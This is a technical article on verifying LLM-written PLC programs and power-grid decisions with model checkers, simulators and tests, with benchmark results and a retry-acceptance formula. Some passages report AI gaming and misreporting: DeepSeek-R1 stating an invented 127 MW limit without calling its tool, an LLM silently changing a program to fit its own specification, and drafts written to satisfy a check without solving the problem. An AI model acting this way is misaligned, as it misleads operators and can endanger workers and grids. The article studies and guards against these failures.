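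Suppose an engineer asks for a program that runs a motor behind a safety guard. Start and Stop are push buttons, and the motor should keep running after the operator releases Start. An LLM writes this:

```
Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop AND GuardWasClosed;
GuardWasClosed := GuardClosed;
```

The program stores the guard's position at the end of each scan and uses it in the next one, so it always acts on an old reading.

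**Compiler.** The names and types are correct, so the program compiles.

A program checks the draft against **static rules** without running the code. The rules require the code to assign each output a value in exactly one place and to use every input, and the draft meets them.

**Model checker.** The engineer states the property "the motor never runs while the guard is open". In symbols it is □(Motor → GuardClosed), where □ means "always". The model checker finds a run that breaks it, with Stop off throughout:

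| Scan | Guard | Start | Motor in the draft | Motor as required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | on | off | on |
| 2 | closed | on | on | on |
| 3 | open | off | **on** | off |
| 4 | open | off | off | off |

In scan 3, the motor runs with the guard open. An engineer can use this run, like a solver's certificate, to confirm the verdict without trusting the tool.

**Simulation.** A simulator runs the program on inputs that a tester has chosen. A test finds the fault if it opens the guard and reads the motor in the same scan, but misses the fault if it reads the motor one scan later.

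The correct repair is to use the current reading:

```
Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop AND GuardClosed;
```

### The program that never starts the motor

The LLM could also repair the draft with `Motor := FALSE;`. The model checker correctly accepts this program, because the motor never runs, even with the guard open. A second property must therefore require the motor to start when it should, but a program can satisfy both properties and still be wrong. Each program below satisfies the property in its row and all those above it.

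| Property | Wrong program that still passes | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The motor is off while the guard is open | `Motor := FALSE;` | never starts |
| 2. The motor runs when Start is on, Stop is off and the guard is closed | `Motor := Start AND NOT Stop AND GuardClosed;` | stops when the operator releases Start |
| 3. A running motor stays on until Stop is on or the guard opens | `Run := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop; Motor := Run AND GuardClosed;` | restarts by itself when someone closes the guard |
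| 4. A motor that is off stays off until Start is on | `Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND GuardClosed;` | ignores Stop |
| 5. The motor is off while Stop is on | none | – |

The program in the third row could injure someone who closes the guard while standing near the machine. Together, the five properties permit exactly one result for each combination of inputs and previous motor state, so no wrong program satisfies them all. A real controller has many outputs, and a complete list of properties for one is rare.

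The wording of the second property matters too. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) distinguishes safety properties, which hold in every state the system can reach, from liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. "The motor eventually starts" is a liveness property, and a program that waits an hour before starting the motor satisfies it. A property with a time limit is more useful, but it requires a timer, which model checkers for PLC programs often can't handle.

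### How many generated programs pass a model checker

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on 117 tasks from Agents4PLC, with 607 properties in total. Each system used the same seven LLMs, and PLCverif with nuXmv checked the finished programs. A program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of its task's properties.

| | Average of seven LLMs | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
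| SemaPLC's agent without its PLC tools and instructions | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| AutoPLC, with repair from compiler messages | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

In SemaPLC's loop, the LLM reviews the program against the requirements, and the system compiles the program and runs it with chosen inputs. The loop doesn't call the model checker used in the evaluation, so the evaluation was independent of the loop. Leaving out the model checker also saved time. A typical task took 71 seconds, compared with 454 for Agents4PLC. After any edit, SemaPLC discards all earlier verdicts and repeats the checks, because even a small change can break something that passed earlier.

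The 80% threshold is too low for a safety function, because every safety property has to hold on a real machine. The tasks have about five properties each. A motor program that ignores the guard satisfies four of its five properties, or 80%, so it would pass.

The threshold makes the scores look too high, but another rule makes them look too low. Tu and colleagues counted a property as failed if the model checker reached no verdict on it. In a separate set of 1,293 programs from SemaPLC, the model checker reached a verdict on 75.7% of the properties for programs without timers or decimal numbers, but on none of the 174 properties for the 32 programs with timers. A low score can therefore reflect the limits of the model checker as well as faults in the code.

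### Who writes the properties

If an LLM writes both the program and the properties to be proved, those properties may be weak or empty. "The motor is on or off" is true of every program. "If the temperature exceeds 500 °C, the motor stops" is also empty if the sensor in the model never reads above 400 °C, because the condition never occurs.

Even published properties contain such errors. PLC engineers working with Tu and colleagues first found faulty properties in 43 of the 117 tasks, and they and later reviewers eventually revised 53. The faults they corrected included wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are always true.

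Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often proofs about ordinary software were empty in *Verified but Vacuous*. They rebuilt an earlier system in which an LLM, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what the result must be. For these, the verifier had proved basic facts, such as that the program finishes, but not that its answer is right. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, so the 94.7% figure reflects the system's design more than the LLM's ability.

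Requiring a postcondition helps, but the postcondition can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their system requires every program to refer to a separately written specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another.

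Faulty code can also mislead the LLM that writes the properties. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a wrong program passed verification against an LLM-written specification. With GPT-5.5, the wrong code had misled the LLM in 81.8% of these cases, and in the others the specification was too weak. In the motor example, an LLM that has seen the faulty draft might write "the motor stops no later than one scan after the guard opens", which the draft satisfies.

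It is therefore safer to write the properties from the description before any code exists, and to have an engineer approve them. Bhat and colleagues tested a way to reduce how much a person has to read. An LLM writes the specification, a checking program and a proof that the two match, and a computer checks the proof. The person only has to compare the specification with the original policy. Agents with these checking programs succeeded in 83.8% of the telephone-support tasks, close to the 87.7% with programs that people had validated by hand.

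The loop should also guard against changes to the code while the LLM writes the properties. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that existing methods don't check whether the LLM has silently changed the program to fit the specification it wrote. Comparing the code before and after this step would catch such changes.

An engineer can test a list of properties by running the model checker on deliberately wrong programs. For the motor, these could include one that never starts it, one that never stops it and, for each input, one that ignores that input. If any of them satisfies every property, the list is too weak. Even if they all fail, the list may be incomplete. The program that restarts the motor by itself could still satisfy every property, because it uses every input.

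### Tests and model checking

A test runs a program on one sequence of inputs. The motor has three on/off inputs, which gives 8 combinations per scan and 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible sequences of ten scans, more than any tester can run.

A model checker avoids this by working through the program's states. The faulty draft remembers only two on/off values between scans, so it has at most four states. Checking 4 × 8 = 32 steps covers every possible run, however long. But the number of states grows quickly. A single 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values. Model checkers can treat many states together, but large programs may still be too big to check fully. Some tools therefore check only runs up to a set length.

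Tests can handle timers and counters, but the result depends on when the tester checks the outputs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight LLMs 301 PLC tasks and ran each generated program alongside a correct one. Across four methods of generating the code, 84.0% of the programs compiled, but only 72.1% gave the right outputs after every scan. The four methods included versions of LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC without their model checkers, so the results don't show how much a model checker would have helped.

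Many of the errors were brief, like the motor's single wrong scan. Chen and colleagues took 157 faulty programs and checked their outputs less often:

| Outputs compared | Faulty programs missed |
|---|---|
| After every scan | 0 of 157 |
| After every second scan | 11 |
| After every fifth scan | 34 |
| After the last scan only | 98 |

An LLM can write the tests too, but many will be wrong. In one part of the study, an LLM wrote the tests before it wrote any code, and the correct program passed only 75 of the 138 sets of tests. A loop that required every test to pass would have rejected correct code almost half the time. Chen and colleagues used the tests only to choose among five candidate programs, which raised the share of correct programs by 1.6 percentage points. Writing five candidates and repairing compiler errors helped more.

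When Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o, its checks accepted 75 programs, 6 of which gave wrong outputs. They also rejected 42 programs that gave correct outputs.

Running the program can still reveal faults that a compiler can't detect. In one of Tu and colleagues' tasks, based on a refinery, the controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. SemaPLC's first draft compiled but used one setpoint for both. A test that simulated low flow returned 2,500 instead of 500, and the LLM then corrected the program.

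Model checking covers every run of a model, so its result applies to the real code or plan only as far as the model matches it. A fixed program such as PLCverif can produce the model from the code. If an LLM writes the model instead, the translation may be wrong. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used GPT-5 to translate written plans into models for a model checker. The checker's verdict on whether a plan was valid was right 95.9% of the time, but some models passed without fully matching the plan's intent.

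A correct model of the program still leaves out the equipment. In the motor model, the guard sensor always works and the motor stops as soon as its output turns off. A real sensor can stick, and a heavy machine keeps turning for a while. An engineer could check the five properties with the model checker, test any timers by comparing every scan, and measure the stopping time on the real machine.

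## Checking power-grid decisions

A power schedule, like the motor program, can satisfy every written rule and still fail on the real equipment. The two-unit example treats the power plants and customers as if they were in one place. But power has to cross lines that can overload, and the voltage has to stay close to its intended value everywhere. Engineers therefore check a schedule in layers, each using a more detailed model of the grid than the last.

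| Layer | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the schedule satisfy its own constraints? | substitute the values into each constraint |
| Power flow | Are all voltages and line loads acceptable? | solve the alternating-current (AC) equations of the network |
| Loss of one element, called N-1 | Are they still acceptable if any one line, transformer or generator fails? | remove each element in turn and repeat the power flow |
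| Stability | Does the grid settle down after a fault? | simulate the seconds after the fault |

### A schedule that fails the fuller network model

Suppose unit A is at a distant power station and unit B is in the town that uses the power, with two identical lines running between them. The $2,200 schedule takes 70 MW from A and 20 MW from B, so the lines must carry 70 MW into the town.

Scheduling models often use a simplified network model called DC power flow. It assumes that the voltage has its intended value everywhere, which leaves one short equation for the flow. The AC model has two:

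```
DC model    P = θ / X

AC model    P = V_A · V_T · sin θ / X
            Q = (V_A · V_T · cos θ − V_T²) / X
```

V_A and V_T are the voltages at the power station and in the town, scaled so that 1 is the intended value. θ is the angle between the two voltages, and X is the reactance of the lines, which measures how strongly they oppose the flow. P is active power, which does useful work, and Q is reactive power, which motors and transformers need for their magnetic fields. A value of 1 means 100 megawatts (MW) for P and 100 megavars (Mvar) for Q. The equations ignore the lines' resistance. *Towards Systematic Generalization for Power Grid Optimization Problems* (2026) gives the general version for unit commitment, with two equations for every junction of the grid in every time period.

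Let X be 0.2 for the two lines together and V_A be 1. The town needs 30 Mvar, and unit B is set to supply none, so all 30 must come over the lines. The DC model shows each line carrying 35 MW and no problem. The AC equations give a town voltage of 0.923, below the usual minimum of 0.95. The DC model can't show the low voltage because it has no variable for voltage.

The operator can correct the voltage by setting B to supply 20 Mvar. The next layer removes one of the lines, which doubles X to 0.4. The total load on a line, in MVA, is √(P² + Q²), and each line here can carry at most 70 MVA.

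| Schedule | Cost | Both lines in service | One line lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70 MW, B 20 MW and no Mvar | $2,200 | voltage 0.923, 41 MVA per line | voltage 0.779, 98 MVA |
| A 70 MW, B 20 MW and 20 Mvar | $2,200 | voltage 0.969, 36 MVA per line | voltage 0.907, 78 MVA |
| A 60 MW, B 30 MW and 20 Mvar | $2,400 | voltage 0.972, 31 MVA per line | voltage 0.922, 66 MVA |

After the loss of a line, engineers often accept voltages down to 0.90. The second schedule meets that limit but overloads the remaining line. A DC check of the same failure would pass this schedule, because the 70 MW flow exactly equals the line's limit. The third schedule passes both layers and costs $200 more. None of the three survives the loss of unit A, because B can supply only 60 MW. A real grid could draw on other units or neighbouring grids.

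The third schedule leaves most of each line's capacity unused in normal operation, which is typical of a grid that has to survive a failure. *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Topological Constraints* (2026) shows this on a larger test grid, where the scheduler had to allow for the loss of one large line and left some capacity free on two others to take over its flow.

The network model can also affect which units should run. *Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact* (2026) took on/off decisions from three approximate models of a 24-bus test grid (a bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect). It then fixed those decisions and solved the AC problem for the remaining variables. The decisions from the model closest to the AC equations led to the lowest cost of unserved demand.

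The last layer covers the moments after a fault. If a short circuit occurs near unit A, the unit can deliver almost no power, but its turbine keeps driving it, so it speeds up. If the protection equipment takes too long to isolate the fault, A falls out of step with the rest of the grid. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten such faults on a test grid. A 160-millisecond fault on one line made the grid unstable, while a 200-millisecond fault on another did not. A fault's duration is therefore a poor guide to its danger, so engineers have to simulate the fault.

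### The unit-commitment pipeline of Hu, Zhao and Yue

The loop that Hu and colleagues published in August 2025, which the first section used as its model, works on the first of these layers. In full, it has seven steps:

1. The operator supplies a description, often a table of generators with notes and the demand for each hour. The system converts everything to the same units.
2. GPT-4 puts the data into a typed schema.
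3. A validator checks the schema. If something fails, the LLM receives a specific message and corrects the data.
4. Starting from a standard unit-commitment template and a few examples, GPT-4 writes a short mathematical specification and then the Gurobi code. The prompt includes reminders about rules that LLMs often leave out, such as the link between a unit's output and its on/off switch.
5. Gurobi solves the model. A trained neural network can suggest which on/off decisions to branch on first, which affects only the speed.
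6. The system compares the schedule with the operator's requirements.
7. If the solver reports an error or infeasibility, or the schedule fails the comparison, the LLM receives a summary of the fault, such as the hours with too little reserve. It edits the data or the constraints, and the system solves again, for at most five rounds.

The last step lets the LLM change data as well as constraints. Hu and colleagues mention precise diagnostics for conflicting inputs, but they don't describe how the system distinguishes a mistyped number from a real shortage, or which constraints the LLM must never relax.

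The paper's conclusion reports 100% success on the test scenarios and a clear advantage over a single LLM call, but the results cover only solving times and optimality gaps. They don't show how many drafts were right at the first attempt, how many repairs were made or how the single LLM call performed.

The gap is also the wrong measure of accuracy, because a solver can reach a gap of zero on a draft that lacks a reserve constraint. Hu and colleagues compared the solver's final gap on the generated formulation with its gap on an expert's, but comparing the two optimal costs would have been a better test. Small gaps were likely anyway, since Gurobi took only 1.79 seconds on average for the 1,000 problems in the main speed test.

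Hu and colleagues exclude infeasible runs from the gap statistics and say they report them separately as validation failures, but the paper gives no count. If the 100% figure is right, the count is zero, but a reader can't confirm this.

Finally, a program generated all the test cases. Cases in the main set have 50 to 100 units and cover a week or a month, while those in a second set have 3 to 60 units and cover one day. The sample prompt is a tidy list of generator data followed by the hourly demand, close to the layout of the schema. An operator's real instructions contain exceptions, gaps and old names for equipment, so the 100% is weak evidence of how the system would handle them. The description of the cases also mentions no lines or voltages, so even a perfect score would leave the other three layers unchecked.

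### Grid-Mind and the 127 MW answer

An LLM can also run the network checks by calling simulators. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, describes an agent that assesses requests to connect a new power plant or a large customer to the grid. The LLM interprets the request and chooses the tools. Ordinary programs run the simulations and apply fixed limits:

| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
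| AC power flow | voltages from 0.95 to 1.05, line loads up to 100% |
| Loss of one element | no new failures, with voltages from 0.90 to 1.10 and line loads up to 110% |
| Stability after a fault | the simulation, normally 10 seconds, finishes with all generators within one full turn of each other |
| Strength of the grid at the connection point | the short-circuit capacity is at least three times the size of the plant |

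The last two checks run only if the user turns them on, and only for solar, wind and battery plants, which connect through power electronics. The strength check is a rough screen for problems that a detailed simulation of the electronics would examine. By default, the second check counts only new failures, so if the loss of one line already overloads another to 112%, a new plant that raises this to 125% still passes. A stricter setting catches such cases.

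During development, Shamseldein asked how much load bus 14 of a standard 118-bus test grid could take. DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without calling the tool that calculates the limit. The verified limit was 3.9 MW, so the answer was about 33 times too high.

The tool finds the limit by repeatedly halving the range. For a range of 0 to 500 MW, it runs the full assessment at 250 MW, then at 125 or 375 MW depending on the result, and so on until the range is less than 1 MW wide. This works only if every connection above the limit fails. If a larger connection passes after a smaller one has failed, the tool instead tests points across the whole range and reports the largest that passed.

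Shamseldein added three safeguards against invented numbers:

- **An instruction in the prompt.** The LLM may not give a value for part of the grid unless a tool produced it. The LLM can still ignore this.
- **Forced tool use.** A program recognises questions about capacity and runs the tool directly, without the LLM. The LLM can't avoid this safeguard, but it covers only the questions that the program recognises.
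- **A scan of the answer.** A program looks for phrases such as "127 MW" and adds a warning if the LLM called no suitable tool. One relevant tool call turns the warning off for the whole answer, even if the number came from somewhere else.

A test of the last two safeguards was inconclusive. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each received eight capacity questions, with and without the safeguards, and neither invented a number. DeepSeek-R1, which had produced the 127 MW figure, called the tool every time. Its failure must therefore be occasional, and eight questions are too few to measure how often it happens or how much the safeguards help.

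In the main test, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool in 84% of 50 scenarios. This figure does not measure whether the final approval or rejection was correct.

A stricter design doesn't let the LLM supply any numbers. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), built for transmission-grid control rooms, the LLM chooses tools and writes explanations, but a separate program inserts every quantity from the simulator's results. A person must approve any action with side effects. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule that a system should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. Their own repair agent cut the total violations in 39 failure cases by 52.3% but fully repaired only 17 of them, which shows why the check has to cover the whole result.

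### Finding the failures that matter

Checking the loss of each element on its own takes one power flow per element, but checking the loss of every pair takes far more. A test grid with 46 lines and transformers has 1,035 pairs, and a national grid has millions. Engineers therefore have to choose which pairs to simulate.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLM agents choose which pairs to simulate. Each agent could simulate 80 of the 1,035 pairs and had to report the 20 most severe. A hidden program then simulated all the pairs and scored the report, giving credit only for pairs the agent had simulated. Because the program was hidden, the agents couldn't adapt their answers to it.

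| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found | Worst pair found, as a share of the true worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Script that starts with the most heavily loaded lines | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Script that mixes three rankings | 22.5% | 100% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 93.2% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the four LLMs. It used all its simulations and supported every pair it reported, but on average it missed 14 of the 20 worst pairs. It also had the simple script as a tool and would have done better by following it. GPT-5.5's results varied widely across eight versions of the same grid, while the script's hardly varied.

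None of the LLMs tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for changing the generators' output. The script that did use the tool lowered the severity of the worst cases by 7.7%. All the simulations used the DC model, so they would not have shown a voltage problem like the one in the town.

In the companion benchmark on stability, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a simulation model of a solar plant that failed all eight quality tests because four control settings were far too high. The agents could change only those four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 did so in nine.

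The agents arrived at different settings, and all of those settings passed the tests, so the tests can't show which ones the real plant has. If the plant runs with the high settings, the edited model hides a danger that remains until somebody changes the plant too.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents rank the ten faults mentioned earlier, simulate the three most dangerous and test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven and a small Qwen model in none. Most failures were errors in operating the simulation software rather than in judging the faults. Every run used the same ten faults, so the scores measure how reliably the agents repeat this task and are not evidence that they would succeed on other grids.

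### When the LLM and the checker read the same wrong record

A simulator is independent of the LLM's reasoning, but the two usually use the same grid data. Suppose the database lists a limit of 70 MVA for each line in the example, but the real limit is 56 MVA. The LLM proposes 60 MW from A and 30 MW from B. The checker calculates that the remaining line would carry 66 MVA after a failure, and approves the proposal because this is below 70 MVA. In the real grid, that line would be 18% overloaded.

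Rafy (2026) tested TwinGridShield, a program that simulates every proposed action on a model of the grid and releases only the safe ones. The actions include opening a line, changing a generator's output and disconnecting some customers. The tests used randomly generated actions instead of an LLM's proposals. In one set of 500 trials, 421 of the actions were unsafe, and TwinGridShield blocked them all.

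That result shows only that the program applies its rules correctly, as Rafy points out, because the same grid model also decided which actions counted as unsafe. Rafy then made the real grid differ from the model. Each figure is the share of unsafe actions that the checker approved:

| Size of the error | Real line limits lower than in the model | Real demand higher or lower than in the model |
|---|---|---|
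| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 5.6% |

Errors in demand did less harm because they were random at each bus and partly cancelled out, whereas the line limits were all too high at once. The tests used a 14-bus grid, the DC model and invented line limits, so the percentages would differ elsewhere.

A safety margin reduces the risk but costs money. If the checker in the example assumed that every limit might be 20% too high, A would have to drop to 50 MW and B rise to 40 MW, at a cost of $2,600. If the 70 MVA limit was correct, the operator would pay an unnecessary $200 an hour.

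Independent measurements can do more than a margin. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studied requests to let solar plants on a local grid export more power, which raises the voltage towards its limit of 1.05. The grid has three phases, each with its own voltage, and many small plants connect to only one. If the records list the wrong phase, the checker predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place. Xia's checker compares each request with readings from four customer meters, then applies part of the change as a trial.

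Suppose a meter reads a voltage of 1.035 and the grid model predicts that a requested change will raise it by 0.010, to 1.045. The request passes the first test, so the system applies half the change. The model predicts a rise of 0.005, but the meter shows a rise of 0.010. The full change would therefore raise the voltage by about 0.020, to 1.055, so the checker rejects it and refers it to an operator.

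| Checker | Unsafe requests approved when a phase record is wrong | Safe requests rejected when the records are right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model with a statistical test for bad data | 42% | 3% |
| The same with a safety margin of 0.5% | 13% | 51% |
| The same with meter readings, no margin | 28% | 21% |
| The same with a trial step, no margin | 21% | 3% |
| The same with meter readings and a trial step, no margin | 12% | 22% |

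The two measurements together stopped about as many unsafe requests as the margin did, but rejected less than half as many safe ones. The safe requests were all within 1% of the voltage limit, and the checker would reject very few safe requests further from it.

The meters failed to catch more errors partly because they are not fully independent of the grid model. The list of which meter belongs to which phase comes from the same records as the model, so a wrong label can mislead the checker about both the prediction and the reading. The trial step depends less on the label because it shows how the grid actually responds, but the effect of a small step can be hard to distinguish from noise in the readings. The same method also helped when the database understated a line's resistance and reactance, lowering the share of unsafe approvals from 24% to 10%.

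Xia also tested LLM agents that had this checker as a tool. With wrong phase records, 9 of 50 unsafe requests ended in a voltage violation when Claude Haiku 5.5 could choose whether to call the checker, and 11 of 50 when it had to call it. With Sonnet 5.5, the numbers were 10 and 13. The checker had approved almost all of these actions, so requiring the agents to call it did not reduce the violations, and giving the checker better evidence would have helped more.

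Anyone who deliberately falsifies data that the LLM and the checker share can exploit the same weakness.

### Use by grid operators

The clearest case of real use is a pilot at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO staff members Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the pilot tool, which reviews requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance. The LLM looks for anomalies in new requests, finds the affected parts of the grid and suggests next steps based on operating procedures and similar past cases. It only advises the operators, who make the decisions.

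Wrong records matter in this work because the maintenance requests feed into later studies of the grid. A checker that relies on an incorrect request can approve a schedule for lines that are not in service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the work to airport security, where a single error can have serious consequences.

CAISO developed the tool with the software company OATI. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the project began with months of interviews with more than 200 CAISO staff. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool was in daily use by the time of a 2026 engineering conference. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, so this is the vendor's account. CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, before the reviewers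 start work, the tool analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services to evaluate AI tools for grid operators. The tests take place in the laboratory's operations centre, not on a live grid.

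The CAISO results can't confirm those from the test grids, because the tasks differ. The CAISO tool helps people review requests, while Hu and colleagues' system writes a schedule and TwinGridShield decides which actions to release. Researchers using a test grid know the right answer and can count every mistake, but the grid is small and its data are tidy. CAISO's data and operating pressures are real, but the published figures cover speed and workload and don't include how many faulty requests the tool missed.

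When an audience member at the conference asked how to test for such misses, the panel recommended comparing the tool with established methods, validating each use separately and keeping people involved. Khuhro's account gives no error rate. The rate matters more as the tool becomes routine, because reviewers may look less closely at requests it has not flagged.

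## Estimating how often an accepted output is right

An operator who receives an accepted schedule needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the quality of the drafts as well as on the check, because the same check can let through many more errors when the drafts are worse.

### The acceptance formula

Suppose a share p of the drafts is correct. The check accepts correct drafts at rate a and wrong drafts at rate b, the false-acceptance rate. Of all drafts, a share p·a is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)·b is wrong and passes. Therefore:

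```
chance that an accepted draft is correct  =  p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)
```

For example, in the main test OPT-Kraken found no error in 281 of DeepSeek's 359 correct drafts and in 26 of the 442 wrong ones, so p is 44.8%, a is 78.3% and b is 5.9%. The formula gives a 91.5% chance that an accepted draft is correct. On harder problems, where perhaps only 10% of the drafts are correct, the same a and b would give 60%.

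*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same formula to training data that a verifier has filtered. The weaker the model that wrote the data, the larger the share of passing answers that are wrong.

### Retrying until a draft passes

Suppose a check accepts every correct draft (a = 1) and 30% of the wrong ones (b = 0.3). Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the LLM gets 90% of its drafts right on the easy tasks and 10% on the hard ones.

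With one attempt per task, the check accepts the draft in 65% of tasks, and 76.9% of those drafts are right. If the LLM keeps writing independent drafts until one passes, every task gets an answer, but only 61.9% of the answers are right.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted answer | Right | Wrong | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 15.0% | 76.9% |
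| 2 | 79.9% | 56.3% | 23.6% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 58.5% | 29.0% | 66.9% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 61.8% | 37.7% | 62.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 61.9% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

The loop produces more right answers in total than a single attempt, but the answers it accepts are less likely to be right. After the first attempt, 90% of the tasks that still have no accepted answer are hard ones, where a passing draft is usually wrong. An answer that passes at the first attempt is right 76.9% of the time, compared with 42.3% at the second and 29.1% at the third. A system should therefore report how many attempts each answer took.

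Per 100 tasks, the second attempt adds 6.3 right answers and 8.6 wrong ones, so retrying is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about three quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm is more than 3.3 times the benefit, using even the first-attempt answers without further review does more harm than good.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that drafts of the same task are independent and that a and b are the same for every task and attempt. Real checks often have fixed blind spots. Suppose the check catches every wrong draft in 70% of the tasks and none in the other 30%. The average b is still 0.3, so with a single attempt the check still accepts 65% of drafts, and 76.9% of those are right. But with unlimited retries, 85% of the answers are right, because in 70% of the tasks the loop continues until the draft is correct, and in the rest it accepts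 the first draft, which is right half the time.

Retries can therefore help or harm at the same average b, and a team can't tell which from a single attempt per task. To find out, it needs several drafts of each task and a record of which wrong drafts pass.

Feedback changes p from one attempt to the next. In the original example, suppose a good error message raises the LLM's success on hard tasks from 10% to 50% after the first attempt. With unlimited retries, 77.6% of the answers are right, slightly more than with one attempt. But the LLM may also use the message to satisfy the check without solving the problem. If b doubles to 0.6 for the later drafts, only 73.0% of the answers are right.

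Solver feedback does help some models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to write formulations and let it revise them over up to five turns. Even before the model was trained on solver feedback, the extra turns raised its accuracy from 85.8% to 90.7% on MAMO-ComplexLP and from 73.0% to 81.6% on OptMATH, another set of hard problems. In one case, the model corrected a reversed inequality after the printed solution held more stock than the warehouse had room for. These scores cover all final answers, so they don't give the error rate among the answers a check would accept.

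ReLoop had the opposite experience on its retail problems, where rewriting after solver errors made more drafts solvable but no more of them correct.

### Research on repeated attempts

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied whether a weak model can match a strong one by writing programs until one passes the tests. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks, then used much larger hidden test sets to decide which were correct. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When a wrong program was counted as four times as bad as a correct one was good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

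They also divided tasks into easy and hard, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the tasks, 58% were easy. The model solved easy tasks in 87% of attempts and hard ones in 13%, and the tests accepted 25% of wrong programs. With these values, 83.5% of accepted programs are right after one attempt and 71.6% with unlimited attempts. The example above is therefore not far from measured behaviour.

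Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for N independent attempts at one task:

```
share of right answers  =  (p·a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)        s = p·a + (1 − p)·b
```

The first factor is the value given by the acceptance formula, and the second is the chance that the check accepts at least one draft. More attempts raise only the second factor, so the product for each task cannot exceed the value given by the formula.

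A low value of a is most harmful when there is only one attempt. In Iyengar's data from software-repair agents, 32.5% of single attempts were correct. Filtering them through an LLM verifier lowered the share of tasks solved to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

A better LLM can also raise b. On one coding benchmark, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so simple tests miss more of them. Its accepted programs can still be more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, the formula would give 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs as right and 97% of GPT-4o's. A team that upgraded to GPT-4o but kept the old b would expect 99.8% and greatly underestimate the remaining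 errors.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one LLM judge with the majority vote of nine calls to judges drawn from a pool of eight. For a given p, how far an accepted answer can be trusted depends only on the ratio b/a, so a larger panel helps if it lowers that ratio.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Effect on b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
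| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 50.7% with one call, 53.4% with nine | 93.1% with one call, 95.5% with nine | slightly worse |
| GPQA (science) | down by a quarter | up by 7% | better |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote confirmed them.

More tests don't help much either when they are based on the same misreading of the task as the draft. *Verification Trap* (2026) had a model write tests from a false reading of the task, then used them to choose among 64 programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 left the rate of avoidable wrong choices almost unchanged on one benchmark and lowered it by at most about three percentage points on another.

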